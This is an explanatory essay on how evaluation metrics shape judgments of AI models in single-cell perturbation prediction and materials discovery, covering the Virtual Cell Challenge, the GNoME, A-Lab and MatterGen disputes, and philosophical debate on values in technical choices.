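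Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But they asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that they ran the models badly. They also noticed that three of the foundation models gave nearly the same prediction for most genes, whichever gene was perturbed.

### The case against the scores

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of this study and to similar studies. They asked why the mean scores so well when it contains no information about the individual gene. One reason is that perturbed cells often differ from controls in ways that have little to do with the chosen gene. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, gives stress responses and the cell cycle as examples. A common score measures the correlation between the predicted and the true change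 from the controls. If all perturbations share most of this change, the mean gets a high correlation.

The other reason is that most genes barely respond to any given perturbation. An ordinary error counts them all equally:

unweighted error = average over all genes of (prediction − truth)²

Mejia and colleagues propose giving more weight to the genes that respond:

weighted error = sum over all genes of weight × (prediction − truth)²

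The weights add up to 1. A gene's weight depends on how clearly its activity under this perturbation differs from its activity under all other perturbations, and squaring the values emphasizes the differences.

In an invented example, a cell has ten genes and only gene 1 responds. Model A predicts no change. Model B predicts most of the real change but also nine changes that do not occur.

| | True change | Weight | Model A predicts | Squared error of A | Model B predicts | Squared error of B |
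|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | −3 | 0.91 | 0 | 9 | −2 | 1 |
| Genes 2 to 10, each | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| **Unweighted error** | | | | **0.90** | | **1.00** |
| **Weighted error** | | | | **8.19** | | **1.00** |

Model A has a lower unweighted error than model B but a much higher weighted error. But a biologist who followed up every change predicted by model B would run ten experiments and confirm one. The weighted error penalizes false alarms only slightly, as does the outcome-weighted score for weather records.

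Mejia and colleagues also set a realistic upper limit for each score by splitting the cells with the same perturbation into two halves and using one half to predict the other. A model that does equally well has errors no larger than the noise in the experiment. On the weighted scores, the mean baseline fell to the bottom of the scale. GEARS, one of the deep-learning models, made better predictions when the team retrained it with the weighted error as its loss function.

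Some of the same researchers extended the argument in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues), which covers 14 datasets and 13 scores. The version published in Nature Biotechnology in 2026 has a more cautious title, in which such models "can" outperform baselines.

This reply is most convincing for comparisons with the mean baseline. It does not explain the result for pairs of genes, because the additive formula uses the measured effect of each gene and so is an informative baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also repeated that test using only the genes that responded most, and got the same overall result.

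Palla accepts that the weighted scores better expose a model that always predicts the mean, but objects that they depend on which perturbations are used for comparison. If these include the test cases, information from the test data leaks into the score. If they include only the training cases, the score depends on how the developers split the data, so results from different splits are hard to compare. Palla suggests taking the weights from an outside source, such as each gene's average activity in large cell atlases.

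### A ranking that turned over

Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, came across the problem by accident while preparing an entry for a contest to predict how cells respond to unfamiliar drugs. The contest used weights of the kind Mejia and colleagues had proposed, with a separate set for each drug. Before these weights were available, they used a substitute that gave each gene one weight for all drugs, with higher weights for genes whose activity varies little.

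They compared six ways of making the prediction. The simplest one that used chemistry was a linear regression on fingerprints, which are lists of 2,048 yes-or-no entries recording which small structures a molecule contains. Another method, retrieval, averages the measured responses to the most similar known drugs. The fusion model is a neural network that combines a description of the molecule with its similarity to known drugs.

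| Model | Error with substitute weights | Rank | Error with contest weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on fingerprints | 0.1100 | 1 | 0.5126 | 5 |
| Neural network, chemistry only | 0.1113 | 2 | 0.4977 | 1 |
| Fusion model | 0.1123 | 3 | 0.5008 | 2 |
| Linear regression on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 | 4 | 0.5109 | 4 |
| Mean response | 0.1155 | 5 | 0.5390 | 6 |
| Retrieval | 0.1166 | 6 | 0.5105 | 3 |

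Bisht and Agarwal concluded at first, using the substitute weights, that a simple baseline, a regression, had won again. With the contest's weights, that regression was the worst of the five methods that use chemistry. They attribute this to its smooth predictions, which miss the genes that a particular drug affects.

The differences are small, with even the best model's error on the contest score only about 8% below that of the mean response. But the differences are probably not due to chance, because the fusion model's advantage over the fingerprint regression held up in a statistical test on 5,611 drugs. Because the neural networks required so much computation, the team ran them on only two of the five test splits for the contest score.

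The study covers one cell line (THP-1, from a human leukaemia), one laboratory method, one dose and one time point, 24 hours after treatment, so it does not show that rankings reverse in other cells. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence by comparing nine models, three of them baselines, on new cell lines, donors, genes and drugs. No model came first on all four types of task, and the rankings changed with the score. On cancer cell lines, for example, one model was best at finding the affected genes and another had the smallest errors in expression.

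A lower error did not reliably mean that the models captured the biology better, either. When Mao and colleagues tested the models on genes less similar to those in the training data, the average error fell by about 10%. But the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to respond most and the 50 that actually responded most also fell, by 23%.

### How contestants raised their scores in 2025

The Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, runs an annual contest called the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the first round, in 2025, it turned down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, one at a time, and measured about 300,000 cells. Contestants received some of the results for training and predicted the rest. More than 1,200 teams took part. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the ranking combined three scores:

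- The perturbation discrimination score measures whether a prediction is closer to the true response for its own gene than to the responses for other genes.
- The differential expression score measures whether the model names the right genes as going up or down.
- The mean absolute error is the average size of the error across all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The rules did not penalize this further, so teams could ignore that score and concentrate on the other two.

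They could then raise the discrimination score by multiplying all their predicted changes by a constant. Suppose only two genes are measured. Turning down gene X changes them by +4 and −4, and turning down gene Y changes both by +1. A model predicts +1 and −1 for gene X, so the pattern is right but the changes are too small. Distance here means the sum of the differences for the two measured genes.

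| Prediction for gene X | Distance to true response for X | Distance to true response for Y | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 6 | 2 | Y (wrong) |
| The same, multiplied by 10: +10, −10 | 12 | 20 | X (right) |

Multiplying the prediction produces the correct match, although it doubles the error and adds no information about the cell. Once a prediction is larger than every true change, its size adds the same amount to every distance, so only the predicted directions affect the match.

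The third-placed team, Outlier, scaled its predictions in this way and published an analysis of the effect. The second-placed team designed its entry around the fact that the discrimination score carried about twice the weight of the differential expression score. The winners, from BioMap Research, trained their model on averaged data and submitted many copies of each predicted average because the differential expression score required many cells. They also gave the model a measure of how often each gene had responded in the training data.

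Other contestants found a shortcut in the information supplied with the task. Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* describes a method that starts with only the average control cell and uses the supplied numbers of cells and RNA molecules to improve the differential expression score. Chu found the method too late to check it on the contest's validation data and tested it only on the training data.

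Simple models did well too. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a regression method from 1970 that led the rankings for a while but finished 15th. The 14th-place team used a small model that trained in minutes, according to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*.

Arc does not consider the scaling effect a fault in itself, and points out that teams still needed real biological signals to do well on differential expression. It did not want to change the rules during the contest, so it added a $100,000 prize for the best average rank across seven scores. Altos Labs won this prize but was not among the top three in the main ranking. Arc concluded that no single score captures a model's quality, and that models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines on all the scores.

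### What changed in 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that a narrow set of scores "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". The new ranking combined six scores. The task was also harder because Arc released no training data, though teams could train on any public or private data. Teams saw only unperturbed cells from six new cell lines, three for practice and three for the final test, and had to predict the effect of turning down a list of genes.

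Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced on 19 November that it had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the final scores and Arc's analysis of them. Illumina scored 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263.

Only 0.0198 points separated second place from seventh. Arc found that changing how a model turns its predicted averages into single cells could shift the score by 0.004 without changing the averages. That shift is about twice the gap between third and fourth place, but far too small to explain Illumina's lead of 0.1051.

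However, much of Illumina's lead may come from its data. The company used its own atlas of gene perturbations in more than 200 cell lines, whereas FlowState combined 222 public datasets. Because the ranking reflects both data and method, it does not show whose method is better.

All the leading teams whose methods are known started with experimental data on the same genes in other cells, then adjusted it to the new cell line. Public data from one widely used cell line covered 277 of the 300 test genes. Even Xaira, which has a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's predictions with such data. This fits the earlier finding by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues that perturbation data from another cell line helped most.

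The method makes predictions that are too similar across cell lines, a weakness that the total score does not show. In the real experiments, the responses of different cell lines to the same perturbation had a similarity of 0.55, while in the ten best models' predictions on the practice data the similarity was between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how cell types differ, and the purpose of the new task was to predict those differences. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, said that the models do not yet add much to measurements from another cell line.

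The best models also predicted too many changes. A perturbation typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500 on the practice data. Xaira's model predicted 122 to 136. A biologist who wanted a short list of affected genes might therefore prefer a model that ranked lower in the contest.

### Tying the score to a use

A score for cell models should measure how well their predictions support users' decisions. Someone looking for a drug that reverses the effects of a disease needs to know whether each gene's expression will rise or fall. Someone choosing ten genes for a follow-up experiment needs to know how many of the ten will respond, and someone choosing a dose needs to know the size of the change. Averaging six scores makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but the average may not measure what any of these users needs.

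The uses can also conflict. Mao and colleagues retrained one model with a loss function that compares whole populations of cells instead of individual ones. The retrained model predicted the right direction of change for 88.0% of the genes that actually responded, up from 79.3%. But the overlap between the predicted and actual 50 most affected genes fell from 14.4% to 4.4%. A developer therefore has to know what the model is for before choosing a version.

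Google DeepMind's CellGemma, released on 1 December 2026, has been tested on both a general score and a practical task. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict how each response differs from the average response, so that it could not succeed by repeating the mean. They compared it with eight other methods in 32 tests, scored by the correlation between predicted and measured changes. CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal that a model could recover given the noise in the data, compared with 33% for the mean baseline and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

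The team then used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. In the laboratory, some of the chosen compounds increased GPNMB levels and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, but the effects varied between cell lines. A suitable score for this use compares the share of the model's chosen compounds that work with the share that work among compounds chosen by a simple baseline and tested in the same experiment.

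## What counts as a new or stable material to an AI model?

In most AI work on materials, a crystal counts as stable if its calculated energy is no higher than that of any mixture of known crystals with the same overall composition. It counts as new if it matches nothing in a chosen set of databases. Both tests contain contestable choices. Since 2023, scientists have disputed results from GNoME, from a robotic laboratory called A-Lab, and from MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. They disagree partly about facts, such as which crystal a sample contained, and partly about what "new" should mean.

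### Energy above the hull

A compound is unstable if its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other substances. Suppose a model proposes the compound A₂B, and the only known substances made of these elements are pure A, pure B and the compound AB. Energies are relative to the pure elements, so A and B count as 0, and AB has an energy of −0.78 electronvolts (eV) per atom. If A₂B splits into AB and pure A, two of every three atoms end up in AB:

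energy of the mixture = ⅔ × (−0.78) + ⅓ × 0 = −0.52 eV per atom

The hull is the lowest energy that known substances can reach at a candidate's composition. The candidate's energy above the hull is its own energy minus the hull energy. If A₂B has an energy of −0.50 eV per atom and the hull is at −0.52, A₂B lies 0.02 eV per atom above the hull. It is unstable under a strict cutoff of 0 but acceptable under a cutoff of 0.05.

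Both cutoffs are defensible. A strict cutoff discards some real materials, because calculated energies contain errors and laboratories sometimes make compounds that lie above the hull. A loose cutoff includes more compounds that will never form. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used both in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced GNoME. They chose candidates for detailed calculation with a cutoff of 0.05 eV, to miss fewer stable ones, but included only crystals on the hull in their final count.

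The result also depends on the density functional. Suppose another functional gives AB an energy of −0.735 eV per atom and leaves A₂B at −0.50. The hull moves up to −0.49, so A₂B is now 0.01 eV below it and stable even under the strict cutoff. (In practice, both energies would change.)

A candidate can also look stable because nobody has calculated the energy of its strongest competitor. GNoME's discoveries pushed at least 5,000 supposedly stable crystals off the hull, and Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that later discoveries could displace GNoME's crystals too. Many of the new crystals also compete with one another, so the team reports both the 2.2 million that were stable compared with earlier databases and the 381,000 that are on the hull when all of them are included.

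Large public databases often disagree about stability. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up 31 compounds that appear in at least two of three databases. Fourteen of them were below the hull in one database and above it in another. Some of these differences come from errors. For two platinum compounds, the databases list different crystal structures for the same formula, and their energies differ by about 0.1 eV per atom, so at least one value must be wrong. Other differences come from the choice of functional. Three compounds lie on the hull under the PBEsol functional but 0.023 to 0.028 eV above it under PBE, the functional most databases use.

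### The functional GNoME inherited

Merchant and colleagues trained GNoME on PBE energies and also used PBE to check its predictions, so the check could show whether GNoME reproduced PBE energies but not whether those energies were accurate. They therefore recalculated some of the crystals with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional. In these calculations, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the tested crystals with four elements.

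If the same shares held for all 381,000 crystals, about 50,000 to 60,000 would no longer count as stable. The Materials Project, the public database on which GNoME's developers first trained it, has a similar weakness, with about 90% of its crystals remaining stable under r²SCAN. PBE also had a practical advantage, because r²SCAN calculations took about five times as long on average. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a large PBE dataset and a much smaller r²SCAN one.

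Some conclusions hold under either type of functional. Zhang, Lee and colleagues grew crystals of LuNiSn₄, a compound of lutetium, nickel and tin, and found that its published structure was wrong (*New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, 2026). The correct structure had a lower energy than the published one under both PBE and a relative of r²SCAN. The Materials Project had already adopted the wrong structure for several related compounds. Reference data in this field can therefore contain experimental mistakes as well as errors from the functional.

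### Crystals that are ordered only on paper

Standard stability calculations apply to crystals at absolute zero that are perfectly ordered, meaning that each position in the repeating pattern holds one particular element. In many real crystals, two or more elements share a position at random. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that about half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally known inorganic crystals, contain some disorder of this kind.

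Heat favours disorder. If two elements share a position equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature, by

temperature × Boltzmann's constant × ln 2

At 1,000 °C (1,273 K), this benefit is about 0.076 eV for each shared position. If half the atoms in the crystal are in such positions, the benefit is 0.038 eV per atom, more than the 0.02 eV that decided the result for A₂B. An ordered crystal can therefore have the lowest energy at absolute zero but be less stable than a disordered one at furnace temperatures. When the disordered crystal cools, its atoms may move too slowly to become ordered.

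In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) mainly object that some of the crystals GNoME counts as new may be variants of known structures. One of its predicted crystals, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two elements have the same charge and almost the same size, so Cheetham and Seshadri expect them to mix, which would make the crystal a variant of the known La₂SeO₂ structure.

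Sorting similar elements into separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical, and they also found signs of this across the whole list of 384,870 crystals. The four most common types of symmetry in the list cover about a third of the crystals, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of known structures.

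Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten GNoME crystals at random and found a known counterpart for every one. But the sample is small. Even if a fifth of GNoME crystals had no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in nine.

Merchant and colleagues used a narrower definition of novelty. Their main method of generating candidates swapped elements in known crystals and allowed only chemical formulas missing from two databases, so the formulas were new by construction. They also had evidence that GNoME predicts real crystals, because 736 of its structures matched ones that experimenters had made independently. They list disorder and the difficulty of making the compounds as open problems, but also describe the result as an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

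An experiment could settle whether TbSmSeO₂ is ordered, and chemists have good reason to doubt the prediction that it is. But whether a known structure with one element swapped counts as new depends on the definition of "new". What counts as a "material" is also a matter of definition. Cheetham and Seshadri reserve the word for compounds with a demonstrated use, and by that standard GNoME has found none. About 11% of the compounds on its list contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a tonne of uranium ore yields less than a milligram. Those predictions could be correct and still be of little use. Cheetham and Seshadri do accept that GNoME's overall compositions are credible.

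The two sides also disagree about how many new types of structure the list contains. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, while Cheetham and Seshadri expect few. Artificial ordering may explain part of this disagreement, because software can classify a known structure as a new type once its elements are sorted into separate positions.

Counts of duplicates also depend on the matching rule. According to a Chemical & Engineering News article reposted as *OT: AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures*, researchers at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in the GNoME data. They estimate that more than 10% of the stable crystals may be near-duplicates of known ones. Exact duplicates are errors, but counting near-duplicates requires someone to decide how similar two structures must be to match. *MC3D* (2025),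 a database of known crystals, deliberately uses a strict rule that treats some similar structures as different, to avoid discarding a distinct one. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) reports that a common, looser method would have merged 126,578 distinct mineral frameworks into 281.

### What A-Lab made

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that plans recipes, mixes and heats powders, and identifies the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) first described it and reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project and Google DeepMind.

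In a reply summarised by Di Gianluca and colleagues, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds, and most of the rest were already in the literature.

A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in 2026 with an *Author Correction*. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and judged four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

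The correction's count of 36 successes leaves part of the dispute unresolved because it includes partly disordered versions of targets, as Di Gianluca and colleagues point out. Leeman and colleagues consider a disordered compound a different material from the ordered one that the database predicted. The two sides could therefore agree on a sample's atomic structure and still disagree about whether A-Lab had succeeded.

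### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Microsoft's researchers asked MatterGen for crystals with particular properties and chose one, TaCr₂O₆, to make in the laboratory. In the product, tantalum and chromium shared the same positions, and the researchers reported it as a disordered version of the prediction. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that it was essentially a known compound, TaCrO₄, first described in 1971. TaCrO₄ has the same disordered structure and was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty.

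Tantalum makes up 33% of the metal atoms in TaCr₂O₆ and 50% in TaCrO₄. Juelsholt reanalysed Microsoft's diffraction data and obtained 43%, slightly closer to the known compound's 50% than to the target's 33%. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. Juelsholt's figure may also be inaccurate, because Microsoft's team did not describe its instrument in enough detail, and a new measurement might be needed to settle the matter.

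Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the compound is new. Tantalum and chromium can mix in these oxides over a continuous range of proportions, so anyone can name a mixture that no one has reported. Juelsholt would count such a mixture as a discovery only if nobody had explored that range, or if the exact proportions mattered for some use. The MatterGen compound was meant to resist compression, but its measured bulk modulus (a measure of that resistance) was 169 gigapascals, below the 181 for TaCrO₄.

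However, no one had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that Microsoft's team had itself acknowledged were likely disordered.

The fault comes partly from the training data. Three versions of TaCrO₄ in MatterGen's training set are ordered, because calculating their energies required giving every atom a definite position. A model trained on such data has little chance to learn that tantalum and chromium mix.

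### One set of experiments, four success rates

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. Their success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

| What counts as a success | Successes out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The target formed, or a disordered version of its predicted structure | 18 |
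| An ordered crystal formed at the target composition | 8 |
| That crystal had a structure that at least one database predicted to be the most stable | 6 |
| The compound was also entirely unreported | 3 |

The success rate is 53% under the loosest definition and 9% under the strictest. Three of the ten disordered cases could be classified higher in the table, because the diffraction data cannot show whether their atoms are ordered.

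The low rate under the strict definitions does not prove that the other compounds cannot exist, since the team tried only one method of making them. Predictions did much better in an earlier project described by Di Gianluca and colleagues. Chemists predicted compounds within one well-understood family and tried to make 16, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure. The purest products were at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, a far larger margin than most of the 34 compounds had.

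The team also looked for signs that could have warned them, such as a high probability of disorder, which a separate machine-learning model estimates from the chemical formula. None of the 14 compounds with a probability above 50% formed as predicted. Eleven compounds had a probability below 20%, lay below the hull in one of the databases and had no vibrations that would make the crystal collapse. Eight of these formed an ordered crystal, but none of the other 23 did. The team assessed these criteria on the same 34 compounds, so the criteria still need to be tested on others.

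The definition of "new" can also determine which method looks best. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compares generative models with ion exchange, a much older method that swaps similar elements in known crystals. According to results from the project's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, 9.2% of the new crystals from ion exchange were stable, compared with 3.0% of MatterGen's. But ion exchange cannot produce a new type of structure, whereas 7.2% of MatterGen's crystals had one, though none of those was stable. Ion exchange therefore looks better if a new formula is enough to make a material new, but a search for new structures requires a generative model and is likely to produce many failures.

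Finding a new type of structure remains hard for these models. Zhang, Lee and colleagues gave MatterGen and another model, DiffCSP++, the chemical formula of their corrected crystal. Neither model reproduced its structure in the attempts allowed, even though the structure consists of two known kinds of layer stacked together.

### Learned force models

Many materials studies now replace most quantum calculations with a learned force model, also called a machine-learning interatomic potential. It predicts a crystal's energy from the positions of its atoms. The force on each atom is the slope of that energy, so the model can also simulate how atoms vibrate, settle into place or move through a crystal.

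Developers train these models on energies and forces calculated with a density functional, so the models reproduce that functional's errors. PBE, for example, makes chemical bonds slightly too weak, and calculated crystals are too large. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues had to correct for this in A-Lab before comparing predicted crystals with diffraction patterns. A force model trained on PBE data will tend to space atoms too widely as well.

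The choice of training structures matters too. Most older datasets come from calculations in which atoms settle into their resting positions, so they contain few structures with atoms far from equilibrium and large forces. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that three models trained on such data, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, systematically underestimated energies and forces away from equilibrium.

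A spring shows why training can miss this fault. Suppose an atom is held in place by a force of

force = stiffness × displacement

with a true stiffness of 10, in units of eV per square ångström, and a model has learned a stiffness of 8. When the atom is 0.01 ångströms from its resting position, the model predicts a force of 0.08 instead of 0.10, an error of 0.02. At 0.1 ångströms, it predicts 0.8 instead of 1.0, an error of 0.2. A squared loss function would penalise the second error 100 times as heavily, but the training data contain few such cases.

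To see how common the fault was, Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 compounds at high temperature and compared the predicted forces with PBE calculations. In more than 90% of the compounds, all three models made the forces too weak. The models also usually underestimated the energy an ion needs to move through a crystal, which matters for batteries. For magnesium ions, the average error was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. At room temperature,

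error in the rate of movement = e^(energy error ÷ 0.026)

so an energy barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes an ion appear to move about 100,000 times too fast. A poor battery material could then look like an excellent one.

Because the error is regular, it is fairly easy to reduce. Deng and colleagues found that one additional quantum calculation for a material removed much of it. Training near equilibrium can also produce good results. Merchant and colleagues trained a force model on GNoME's much larger collection of crystals settling toward equilibrium, and it predicted forces well in high-temperature simulations it had not seen. They did not report the measure of softening that Deng and colleagues later used, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

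Underestimating forces matters more for some uses than for others. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a learned force model, MatterSim, to check whether vibrations would make their crystals collapse. A model that underestimates every force by 20% gives vibration frequencies that are too low, but it does not make stable vibrations appear unstable. The same model would give badly wrong rates of ion movement.

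MatPES, a public dataset released in 2025, changes both the choice of structures and the choice of functional. Its structures come from simulations of moving atoms, so more of them are away from equilibrium. It provides energies and forces from both PBE and r²SCAN, so a developer can train the same model once with each functional and measure how much the functional alone changes a prediction. But a user who switches to the r²SCAN version must also recalculate the hull with r²SCAN, because comparing a candidate's energy under one functional with a hull from another can make the candidate look stable or unstable for no physical reason.

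### A benchmark with one functional as the truth

Matbench Discovery is a widely used public ranking of models that predict stability. In its main test, models predict which of about 257,000 candidate crystals are stable. The candidates come from swapping elements in Materials Project crystals, and the correct answers come from PBE energies and the Materials Project's hull. A model therefore gets a perfect score if its predictions match the PBE results for every crystal.

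Suppose the test contains 1,000 crystals that are stable under PBE, and 84% to 87% of them are also stable under r²SCAN, as was the case for GNoME's discoveries. A model that reproduced r²SCAN perfectly would classify 130 to 160 of the crystals as unstable, and the benchmark would count each one as an error. It would therefore rank below a model that reproduced PBE perfectly, which would have no errors, even though r²SCAN is generally the more accurate functional.

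The ranking is still useful to someone who wants a fast substitute for PBE calculations, because it measures how good the substitute is. It is less useful to a chemist who wants to know which compounds will form in a furnace. Testing that would require a large set of laboratory results, including the failed attempts that chemists seldom publish. Di Gianluca and colleagues published their failed attempts and urge others to do the same, so that developers can learn which predictions fail.

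## When is a technical choice also a value judgment?

A technical choice is also a value judgment when the evidence does not settle it and the options lead to different errors, some more harmful than others. The stability cutoff for crystals is a simple case, because a laboratory cannot calculate whether it is worse to miss a real material or to pursue one that will never form. Philosophers agree that some technical choices are value judgments, but disagree about how many.

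### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the argument from inductive risk in 1953. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, give the example of a batch of parachutes. The claim that all of them will open needs stronger evidence than the claim that customers will like a new shampoo bottle.

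A simple calculation shows how the standard shifts. Accepting a claim has a lower expected harm than rejecting it when

probability that the claim is true > harm of false acceptance ÷ (harm of false acceptance + harm of false rejection)

How probable a claim must be before someone acts on it depends on how bad each possible error would be. If wrongly accepting the claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability must be above 50%. If passing defective parachutes is 999 times as bad as scrapping sound ones, the probability that the parachutes are sound must be above 99.9%. For a flood agency that considers a missed flood three times as bad as a false alarm, a chance of flooding above 25% justifies a warning.

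In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument beyond researchers' final conclusions to the methods used to reach them. Researchers testing whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, may find some tumours hard to classify. If they count the unclear ones as malignant, they are less likely to declare a dangerous chemical safe but more likely to declare a harmless one dangerous. Douglas holds that values may properly influence such a choice if three conditions are met: it is very uncertain which option is more accurate, the options tend to produce different errors, and some of those errors would foreseeably be especially bad.

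Many choices fail the last condition. In a very abstract field, scientists may judge that no error would have particularly serious consequences. *why values and science* (2016) points out that this is itself a value judgment, but accepts that this makes no practical difference if everyone agrees with the judgment.

### The value-free ideal

According to the value-free ideal, scientists should not let social, ethical or political values influence how they evaluate evidence. Its defenders accept that values influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers. In 1956, Richard Jeffrey defended the ideal against Rudner by arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. In his view, scientists assign probabilities, and decision makers judge whether a probability is high enough to act on. For example, a forecaster can report a 30% chance of flooding without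 knowing that the flood agency acts at 25% and a local farmer at 50%.

Critics reply that the probability is itself uncertain. Someone who reports 30% has accepted that 30% is about right, and being wrong about that can also do harm. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, describes a prominent climate study whose report stated that users could generally rely on its probabilities between the 10% and 90% levels. The same report acknowledged elsewhere that the study had left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Planners who took the numbers at face value might have made worse decisions than they would have with a vaguer but more accurate range.

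### Values in the history of a climate model

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg raised a different objection, based on how climate models develop over time. Parker reconstructs Winsberg's later version in four steps:

1. Scientists derive the probabilities of future climate changes from the spread of results across existing models.
2. That spread depends on past choices, such as which physical process to add next and how to represent it.
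3. Scientific reasons often do not single out one option, and social values fill the gap.
4. Nobody can work out how each past choice affected the results, so scientists cannot correct the probabilities for it.

The fourth step depends on how old choices constrain new ones. Parker and Winsberg describe a model in which one process is represented crudely, and a later team represents a second process in a way that partly cancels the error. Ten years later, improving the representation of the first process could make the whole model worse, so modellers leave it alone. The first team's priorities therefore still affect the results. AI developers who copy the loss weights of an earlier weather model similarly inherit the priorities of the people who chose them.

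Parker accepts that scientific reasons often don't settle such choices, but doubts that social values usually do. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the code, because its members know the subject, or because a leading centre has added it. Parker also objects that giving precise probabilities for climate change implies more knowledge than anyone has. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) instead uses broad categories, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

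When results are reported in broad categories, small differences between them may not affect the report. Suppose a model tuned for the North Atlantic gives a 72% chance of some change, and the same model tuned for tropical rain gives 78%. Both results count as "likely", so the choice of tuning does not affect the report. If the two versions gave 62% and 70%, the results would fall into different categories and the choice would matter. Parker therefore concludes that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of values, but does not deny that influence.

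Parker and Winsberg make a more general argument that does not depend on anyone preferring one type of error to another. Ideally, scientists would calculate the probability of a hypothesis from the new evidence and everything they already know. In practice, this is too difficult, so they use a simplified model in place of part of their knowledge. How the model's builders simplify it depends on what they most want to predict. A national weather service, for example, may care most about rain and surface temperature in its own country. If the builders had had other priorities, scientists would have calculated a different probability from the same evidence and knowledge.

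When a weather service gives priority to rainfall at home, people who depend on the quantities it neglected receive less accurate probabilities, and they cannot tell this from the numbers. This influence differs from wishful thinking because the service has not decided how much rain to predict.

Kristen Intemann, another philosopher of science, accepts that values play a part and asks which ones are legitimate. On the aims approach, scientists may rely on social values in a modelling decision to the extent that this promotes scientific and social aims that the people affected have democratically endorsed. Intemann applies this to tuning. A model adjusted to divide rainfall correctly between land and sea around the islands of Southeast Asia may become worse at representing week-to-week changes in tropical weather. The adjusted model is more useful for long-term planning, and the unadjusted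 one for preparing for extreme monsoon rain. Physics cannot determine which use matters more, so the people who will use the predictions or live with the consequences should decide. Their preferences are hard to establish when a model has users in many countries.

### Can evidence remove the influence?

Cassini (2022), in *Simulation models and probabilities*, defends the value-free ideal using Bayesian statistics, in which scientists start with a prior probability and update it as evidence arrives. Cassini accepts that values influence which models scientists build and how people use them, but argues that values have a negligible effect on the calculated probabilities. If a test is prone to false alarms, scientists can allow for this when they interpret a positive result. If values have affected the prior probabilities, new evidence will gradually remove the effect.

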